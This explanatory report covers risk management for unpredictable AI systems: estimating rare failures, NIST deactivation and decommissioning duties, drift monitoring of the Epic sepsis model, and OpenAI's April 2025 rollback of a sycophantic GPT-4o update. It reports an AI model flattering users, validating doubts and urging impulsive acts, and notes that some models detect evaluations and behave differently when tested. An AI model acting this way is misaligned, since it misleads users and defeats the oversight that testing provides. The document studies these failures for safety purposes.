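# Risk management, liability and obsolescence planning for AI systems whose behaviour is hard to predict

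## Why some AI failures cannot be foreseen, and what can be done about them

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong with a product or activity, judging how likely and how serious each possibility is, and reducing the danger to a level that someone is willing to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The identification and analysis stages are hard to apply to AI systems because they require listing the ways a system can fail and estimating, at least roughly, how likely each one is. For many current systems, especially large language models (programs that produce text one fragment at a time), nobody can complete that list before release, and the estimates are often guesses.

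A provider develops an AI system or model and makes it available. A deployer uses it in its own work or service, as a bank does when it answers customers with a chatbot built on another company's model. One company can be both. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk management framework for organisations that build or use AI. According to the framework, providers often lack information about how customers will use a system, while deployers may not recognise that their particular use carries risks the provider had not considered.

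An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but did not. For example, if a chatbot gives a nurse a dangerous dose, the event is an incident if the patient receives it and a near miss if a pharmacist spots the error in time. Usage varies. The OECD policy paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. Laws that require companies to report incidents define the term more narrowly.

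### Where the unpredictability comes from

A language model accepts any text as input. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, or fragments of text, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while widely used models receive billions a day.

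The same input can also produce different outputs. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same question can get a good answer ninety-nine times and a bad one on the hundredth. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests, without any trick wording, to five small safety-trained models. When they took one answer per request, choosing the most probable token at every step, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A large commercial model may do better than these small open ones, but random drawing can produce its rare answers too.

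After release, a system can become less accurate than it was in testing as its users and data change. Providers also change the system, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Small tests may not show whether the change helped. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model fine-tuned to write one security-sensitive line of code correctly. A test of 2,000 runs typically found no failures in either the old version or the new one. The new version did fail less often, but establishing that took a few hundred thousand runs.

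Small error rates accumulate in AI agents, which carry out tasks through a chain of actions such as running code or sending messages. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a 100-step task goes wrong almost 10% of the time. In practice, an early mistake also changes the situation the agent faces at its next step, and some agents end up acting outside their task.

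Some AI models can detect when they are being evaluated, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers. Laboratory tests may therefore not show how these models behave in real use.

### Which output, how often, and what kind

People use the word "unpredictable" for three different gaps in knowledge, and an example from Reichherzer and colleagues shows all three. A model must complete a line of Python that compares two secret tokens, such as a stored password code and the one a visitor supplied. It can write a safe comparison, whose running time reveals nothing about the tokens, or a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret to an attacker.

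A programmer who uses this model does not know which version the next run will produce. If they know the odds, they can still plan for the losses, as a casino does. Often, though, they do not know whether the unsafe line appears once in 10,000 runs or once in a million. A programmer who has never heard of timing attacks does not even know to look for that line, and will miss it however many runs they check.

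More and better sampling can establish how often a known failure occurs, but it does not help with a kind of failure that no one has thought to check for. Protection against that kind has to come from people who notice odd behaviour while the system is in use and have the means to stop it.

### Risk when the probability is unknown

In NIST's framework, risk combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. The usual shorthand is a product:

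risk = probability × severity

If a chatbot handles a million requests a day and makes a billing error costing the customer $20 once in every 100,000 requests, it makes ten errors a day, for an expected loss of $200 a day. The company can compare that loss with the price of a fix and decide whether to make it.

Now suppose the company knows only that the error rate lies between zero and one in 1,000. The expected loss then lies between zero and $20,000 a day, and choosing a single figure within that range is a matter of judgement. The absence of errors so far does not justify choosing zero because, as NIST points out, being unable to measure a risk does not make it either low or high. The top of the range is a more cautious choice, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not yet occurred, warns that using an upper bound as the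 probability may backfire in later calculations. A company that did this for every hazard would rank the least tested ones as the most dangerous, and might spend its money on them while a smaller but well-documented problem continued to hurt people.

Expected loss has two other weaknesses that matter for AI in particular. It leaves out any kind of failure that nobody has imagined, and it doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. A thousand errors spread over a year give the same expected loss as a thousand in one afternoon, but the emergencies are very different. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to look for correlated failures, in which one model makes the same mistake across many high-stakes settings.

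### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Testers who have seen no failures can still estimate an upper limit for the failure rate. If n independent trials produce no failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, for n above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

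The derivation is short. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Find the p at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in the tests more than 95% of the time.

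After 3,000 tests without a failure, the ceiling on the failure rate is 0.1%. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but nobody can tell from these tests. To bring the ceiling down to one failure a day, a provider would need three million tests without a failure and, strictly speaking, would have to repeat them after every update.

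Even this estimate is usually too optimistic. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, states that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, but test writers often produce many variants of the same question. Suppose that 3,000 prompts consist of 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and that all the wordings of a question succeed or fail together. The tests then provide only as much evidence as 100 independent trials, so the ceiling rises to 3%, and the results are consistent with up to 30,000 failures a day. Most real test sets probably fall between this case and full independence.

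Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a query could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a clean result on one phrasing may be weak evidence about another. Users also bring inputs that testers never sampled. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), such changes in inputs, whether deliberate attacks or accidental, can make catastrophic failures significantly more common. A bound that testers calculated on their own prompts does not carry over to these changed inputs.

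### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Since 2025 researchers have found ways to do better than counting failures. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extrapolate from bad queries to worse ones. They begin with the probability that a given query elicits the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even when every answer so far has looked safe. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores in the test set, and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. They then extend the line to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of worst-query risk, 34% of forecasts were too low, which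 is the dangerous direction because it understates the risk. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

Another approach makes a failure more common so that it can be measured, then calculates how often it would occur in the original model. Angell and colleagues add a "steering" signal to a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, then correct for the change using importance sampling. If the steered model is 100 times more likely than the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts for one hundredth. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be no failures about 95% of the time.

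Reichherzer and colleagues get the same effect by running a fine-tune in reverse. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, push the model back along that difference and past its starting point until failures are frequent, and measure failures there. In the example of the secret tokens, 1,024 runs of the altered model gave 124 failures. The token probabilities of those 124 also show how quickly the failure rate falls as the alteration weakens, so the researchers can extend a line to estimate the real model's failure rate. Across 41 targets, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of directly measured reference values, and the method estimated rates near one in 100,000 with about 1,000 labelled runs. It relies on the line staying roughly straight, which the researchers observed but cannot guarantee.

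In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start generating many answers and repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards the unfinished ones that seem likely to end in the failure, without altering the model.

These methods are large improvements on brute force, but they still have limits. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can occur many times. It also describes a weakness of importance sampling: if the altered model seldom produces one form of the failure, the estimate can become wildly unstable. Most of these methods also need access to a model's internals or its full token probabilities, which a provider has but a deployer renting the model over the internet usually lacks. More fundamentally, the researcher has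 to specify the failure in advance so that a person or a program can label it. The methods are therefore good at estimating how often a known failure occurs, but they don't help find unknown kinds of failure.

### Duties after release

Some protection therefore has to come once a system is in use. Someone has to monitor it and prepare a fallback for when it cannot safely continue normal operation. Someone also has to report incidents, and preferably near misses, which can reveal a kind of failure before it hurts anyone. People who are harmed need compensation, and the system needs an orderly retirement.

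NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the AI Risk Management Framework that lists what organisations should achieve, touches on most of these duties. It includes monitoring in production (Measure 2.4), systems that can fail safely beyond the limits of their knowledge (Measure 2.6), procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk (Manage 2.3), and telling affected communities about incidents and errors (Manage 4.3). The framework mentions transferring risk, for instance through insurance, but mostly does not cover compensation, since liability law determines who must pay an injured person.

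Two provisions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework concern switching systems off. Under Manage 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms, and people with clear responsibility, to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST's guidance lists occasions for doing so, including when a risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance, when the organisation lacks the capacity to fix the problem, and when nobody can reduce an impending danger in time. It suggests reviewing the deactivation thresholds regularly, planning for backup systems, preserving material for forensic and legal review, and setting criteria for returning a repaired component to service. A risk threshold is hard to apply when the probability is unknown, so in practice it probably has to be something an operator can see, such as a number of complaints or a single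 severe event.

Govern 1.7 covers decommissioning, NIST's term for permanent withdrawal. Organisations should phase systems out safely, without adding to risk or losing trust. NIST advises against deleting models indiscriminately, because regulators or investigators may need them later. It suggests storing a model for an established period with the data needed to run or understand it. The decommissioning plan should also cover other systems that depend on the model and, where appropriate, the move to a replacement. In a 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST added users' emotional entanglement with a system to the factors to consider.

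The framework says that everyone involved shares responsibility, but it does not specify which company should do all this. Barrett and colleagues offer a more usable rule, under which an organisation takes on a task when it has substantially more information or capability for it than others in the chain. The provider would then estimate rare failures, and the deployer would do much of the monitoring of a particular workplace. Neither document is binding. NIST is now revising the framework and will then update the accompanying *AI RMF Playbook*, a collection of suggested actions.

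## A hospital sepsis alert: noticing when a deployed model is wrong

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates which hospital patients are about to develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its provider, Epic Systems, sells electronic health record software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. Hundreds of hospitals have deployed the model. It is far simpler than a language model and always gives the same score for the same patient data. Even so, it took outside researchers to show how poorly it performed at one large hospital, and nurses to notice when its behaviour changed.

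About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. A reliable early warning would therefore be valuable.

Epic released the first version in 2018. It multiplies items in the patient's record by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Each health system chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, an alert prompts staff to check for sepsis and consider treatment.

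Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The curve plots the share of septic patients who trigger an alert against the share of other patients who do, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

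### The test at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked these figures on 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The patients had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63. The researchers set the alert threshold at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. Their published totals give the following breakdown:

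| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert, compared with just under 7% of all hospitalisations and 5% of those without an alert. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients with alerts to find one case.

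Doctors were already treating many of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said that a higher threshold would suit attending doctors and nurses, and that each health system needs to tune the model before using it. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

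The point about thresholds is fair for false alarms, but a higher threshold can only lower the number of cases caught, and the model already missed two thirds of them at a threshold of 6. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

A better explanation for the gap is that Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told IHPI that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

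University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital. Dutta and colleagues report that in this study the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy probably reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis.

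### April 2020

The Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI had the alerts switched off in April 2020, before any of this research appeared. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the committee's chair, attributes the decision to spurious alerts after COVID-19 changed the hospital's patient population. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many patients had a fever because of a virus.

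Nurses had complained that there were too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the complaint against data from four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the weeks before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

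It is less clear whether the model had become less accurate, which Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a good model would also have flagged a larger share of them. The committee had grounds to pause the alerts either way. The researchers point out that even correct alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward, and that hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis.

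The switch-off was temporary, unlike the retirement of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Michigan resumed using the original model's alerts before moving to a revised version in late 2024.

The patients in the 2021 validation all came to the hospital before the pandemic, so the model was already performing poorly there before COVID-19. A hospital that checked only for drift, meaning a decline from earlier performance, would have missed a model that had performed poorly all along.

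### How a hospital can monitor for drift

A hospital therefore needs its own baseline before it can look for changes. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently at first, without showing clinicians its scores. The hospital can then compare the scores with what happened to the patients and decide whether to use the model, and at what threshold.

Once the alerts are live, the quickest checks are on the model's inputs. Staff can track the average and spread of each measurement, the share of missing values, and the age and diagnoses of the patients. Finlayson and colleagues list several ways inputs can change while the model stays the same. A more sensitive blood test for heart damage changes what a detectable result means, and a new set of diagnostic codes can break a model built on the old set. A routine update to the record software may redefine a variable. Faults introduced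 by an update to the model itself, as in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, need different checks. The hospital can also track the model's output, most simply the share of patients who trigger an alert.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If 200 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 should develop sepsis. If 40 do, the predicted risk is too low, although the model may still rank patients in the right order and keep the same AUC. The score from Epic's model is not a probability, and a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so before checking calibration the hospital has to work out how often past patients with each score developed sepsis.

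Outcome checks compare alerts with confirmed cases and recalculate the sensitivity, the AUC and the share of alerts that were right. Dutta and colleagues did this weekly for a revised version of the model between March and August 2024, and found no drift. Five months may be too short to see a slow decline. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a different sepsis model on patients from 2017 to 2019. That model had been trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Per 100 of the later patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than before.

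### A worked example

A standard score expresses how unusual a new figure is compared with its normal variation:

z = (this week's value − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

Wong, Cao and colleagues published weekly figures from which a hospital could calculate a threshold for investigation. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert was 8.6%, 8.5%, 8.8%, 9.0%, 9.6%, 9.4%, 9.6% and 8.8%. The average is 9.03%, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.431 percentage points. Factories commonly investigate any quality measurement more than three standard deviations from the average. By that rule, a hospital would investigate a share above 10.3%.

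| Week beginning, days after first case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with alert | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 0.8 |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 14.3 |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 26.7 |

The score passes three in the second week, when it reaches (10.60 − 9.03) / 0.431 = 3.6. A hospital group tracking this score would have had a warning about two weeks after its first COVID-19 case. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first case. A single hospital's figures are noisier than the combined figures of 24, so its warning might have come later. Eight weeks is also a short baseline.

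The choice of measure also affects when a warning comes. In the second week the number of alerts was slightly below its earlier average, and the share rose only because there were fewer patients. The same rule applied to the raw count would not have given a warning until the week beginning on day 21, though the count is closer to what nurses experience. Neither figure shows whether the alerts were wrong, so a high score is a reason to investigate the model and perhaps to pause it.

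### Deciding when to act

The hospital can agree in advance on a standard score that triggers a review, a higher one at which a named person may pause the alerts, and how staff will find septic patients during a pause. The right levels depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Pausing the alerts could delay treatment if the model is good, but does little harm if it is poor.

The remedy depends on the cause. According to Finlayson and colleagues, a change in how common a disease is may require only recalibration, while a new treatment or a new type of patient may require retraining. For unexpected events such as a new disease, one option they recommend is turning the model off temporarily. They also want hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report odd behaviour, and to tell whoever reported it what happened next. This seems sensible, because nurses' complaints, rather than a statistic,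 led to the pause at Michigan.

### Late outcomes and altered outcomes

Comparing a model's predictions with patient outcomes is the most direct way to test it, but the outcomes take time to arrive. Singh told IHPI that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards, but that it is often unclear during the illness. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered four health systems, where the typical septic patient stayed between 6 and 11 days. If a hospital waits for patients to go home before counting its cases, its count is therefore always at least a week or so behind. If it counts earlier, it includes mostly short stays, which tend to be those of healthier patients.

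The weekly number of cases is also small. Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases in the four months of that study, or about 79 a week. If the model's sensitivity fell from 60% to 50%, the drop would be less than two standard errors in any one week, so chance could easily account for it. The hospital would need several weeks of data to be confident that the drop was real.

A harder problem is that an alert changes what happens to the patient. Suppose that 100 patients who are heading for sepsis trigger an alert, and early antibiotics prevent it in 30 of them. The records will show those 30 correct alerts as false alarms, which makes the model look less accurate than it is.

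The opposite bias is also possible. Many researchers use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. When they apply it to hospital records, they usually count an infection as suspected if a doctor ordered both a body fluid culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and so help create the case it seems to have predicted. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) raises this possibility for two county emergency departments that were using the first version of the model.

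Wong, Currey and colleagues could not rule it out in their own study either. They were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the hospitals introduced the new model. The hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model, so doctors' behaviour probably changed little. Silent running avoids the problem, but these hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and did not want to turn them off for a study.

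### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single weighted sum. Epic trained it on cases that met the Sepsis-3 definition, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original despite several critical studies.

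The second version ranks patients better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated both on 227,091 hospital visits, after each health system had tuned the second version locally. Its AUCs were between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The researchers then set the threshold at each site so that the second version caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

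The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. At Michigan the researchers also had to leave out 30% of septic patients because they met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score in that situation.

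Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently during 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern US. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, but 0.94 or 0.85 under two other official definitions, so differences between published studies may come partly from the definition used. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, typically 3.4 hours early. Only 11% of the patients it flagged at that threshold had sepsis, and the share did not exceed half at any threshold.

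Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that the usual way of evaluating such models overstates their performance. It takes one score per hospital stay. For a patient with sepsis, that was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for anyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later became septic. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm about them.

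The researchers calculated an AUC of 0.86 in this way from 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. They then checked every hour whether a high score in the previous two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight. The AUC dropped to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. These hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, and studies of tuned versions found smaller drops, so 0.62 may be near the low end.

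Their result for muted alerts is perhaps more worrying. Hospitals often silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can suppress a later, correct alert. A hospital that evaluates the scores but not its muting rule may not be testing the system its nurses use.

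None of these studies shows whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study of Epic's model that suggests they might. It reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began, but it compared two periods and relied on billing codes. Staff paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases.

### US rules on changing and monitoring medical AI

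A model that drifts will need changes, and in the United States the maker of a medical device may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make them. The maker of a device that uses AI can ask for this permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the changes without a new application for each one.

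The provider of a sepsis model might, for example, propose to retrain it every year on recent patients and release the new version only if it outperformed the old one on a fixed test. The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024) and the current version in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. But an approved device is exempt from a further application only if the change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

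Such a plan lets the maker repair a model faster if someone has noticed the fault and the maker foresaw that kind of repair. It would have been of limited use in April 2020, because Epic could not have retrained its model on COVID-19 patients until enough of them had been treated in hospital and their outcomes were known.

Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the FDA has relaxed its oversight of clinical prediction tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. It is debatable how well a nurse can review a score that a proprietary model calculates from dozens of inputs. When the FDA oversees a tool less closely, the hospital has to do more of the monitoring.

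FDA policy on monitoring after release is less settled than its policy on changes. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on the whole life of AI devices. In it, the agency warns that performance may degrade in real use and says manufacturers should generally have a plan to detect and respond to this, as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports. In April 2026 the FDA's device centre still planned to issue the final version, according to MedTech Dive.

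The FDA has been asking how such monitoring should work. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) describes a request for comments that ran until 1 December 2025. Its topics included what should trigger action and what response should follow, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, so the FDA had evidently not settled on its own thresholds. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which again included questions about monitoring after release (FDA, 2026).

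The FDA expects that monitoring plans will reduce recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or removes a faulty product. Recalls are a weak way to detect drift because they usually depend on someone tracing a problem to the product, and drift may affect one hospital while the same software works acceptably at another. A hospital that pauses its own alerts, as Michigan did, does not start a recall. Recall counts for AI devices therefore probably understate how often the devices stop working well.

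*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, December 2026) reports that more than 1,600 AI devices have FDA authorisation, but regulators have had no central way to track their performance in hospitals. Yesil reports that the agency has commissioned a system to do so.

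## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default language model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI had launched the model in May 2024 and updated it several times. The update of 25 April made it flatter users and agree with them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. Three days later, OpenAI began rolling the model back to an earlier version.

The sepsis model at Michigan Medicine had stayed the same while the patients changed. In this case, OpenAI changed the model for the same users, so it could choose when to make the change and how many people to expose to it.

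### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained right away. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

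By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, released on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), released on 2 May, described how the company tests updates. It also acknowledged that the model had gone beyond flattery by validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

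### What each check showed

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful. The version they released, which staff called HH, had passed through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge its manner | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
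| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | HH was among the best candidates, but no test covered sycophancy |
| A/B test | A small number of users get the new version, and staff compare ratings and usage with the old one | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

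The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If their report is right, people inside the company had identified the fault before release, and better detection alone would not have prevented the release. Either way, OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have supported the testers' concerns, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

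### How user ratings can teach flattery

After its initial training, a model such as GPT-4o goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

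A small example with invented numbers shows what this can do. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

honest = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

With a weight of 0.2 on approval, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer 0.66. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. The order changes when the weight passes one third, so a modest change in this weight can reverse what the model learns to do.

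OpenAI's early assessment was similar. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse in some cases. Neither explanation mentions retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared, so the diagnosis is plausible but unproven.

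Studies of open models, whose training stages outsiders can inspect, disagree on how much user preferences contribute to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions from five model families. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before the later stages of training, but present in every model that had been through them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) did not find training on preferences to be the main cause of any form of sycophancy it measured. Some forms rose sharply earlier, when the models learned from example answers.

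However, Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found a model in which preference training had a large effect. Telling the model that the user had already settled on an option raised its agreement by 19 percentage points before that training and by 42 points after it. These studies are about where sycophancy first comes from. But OpenAI was changing a model that was already somewhat sycophantic, and user ratings could have made the sycophancy worse even if they did not create it.

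### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a provider gives a new version to a small random share of users, perhaps 1%, and compares them with everyone else. If nothing goes wrong during a set period, it raises the share to 5%, then 25%, and so on. An A/B test can serve as the first stage. OpenAI ran an A/B test in April 2025, but the general release that followed reached everyone by the day after it began.

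The method works only if staff decide in advance what to measure and what result would stop the release. Otherwise, like OpenAI, they have to weigh a vague worry against favourable figures when the update is ready for release. To test for sycophancy, staff might give both versions 2,000 prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan, and stop the release if the new version's endorsement rate is at least two percentage points higher than the old one's. If the old version endorsed 10% of the plans, chance alone would produce such a rise only about 2% of the time.

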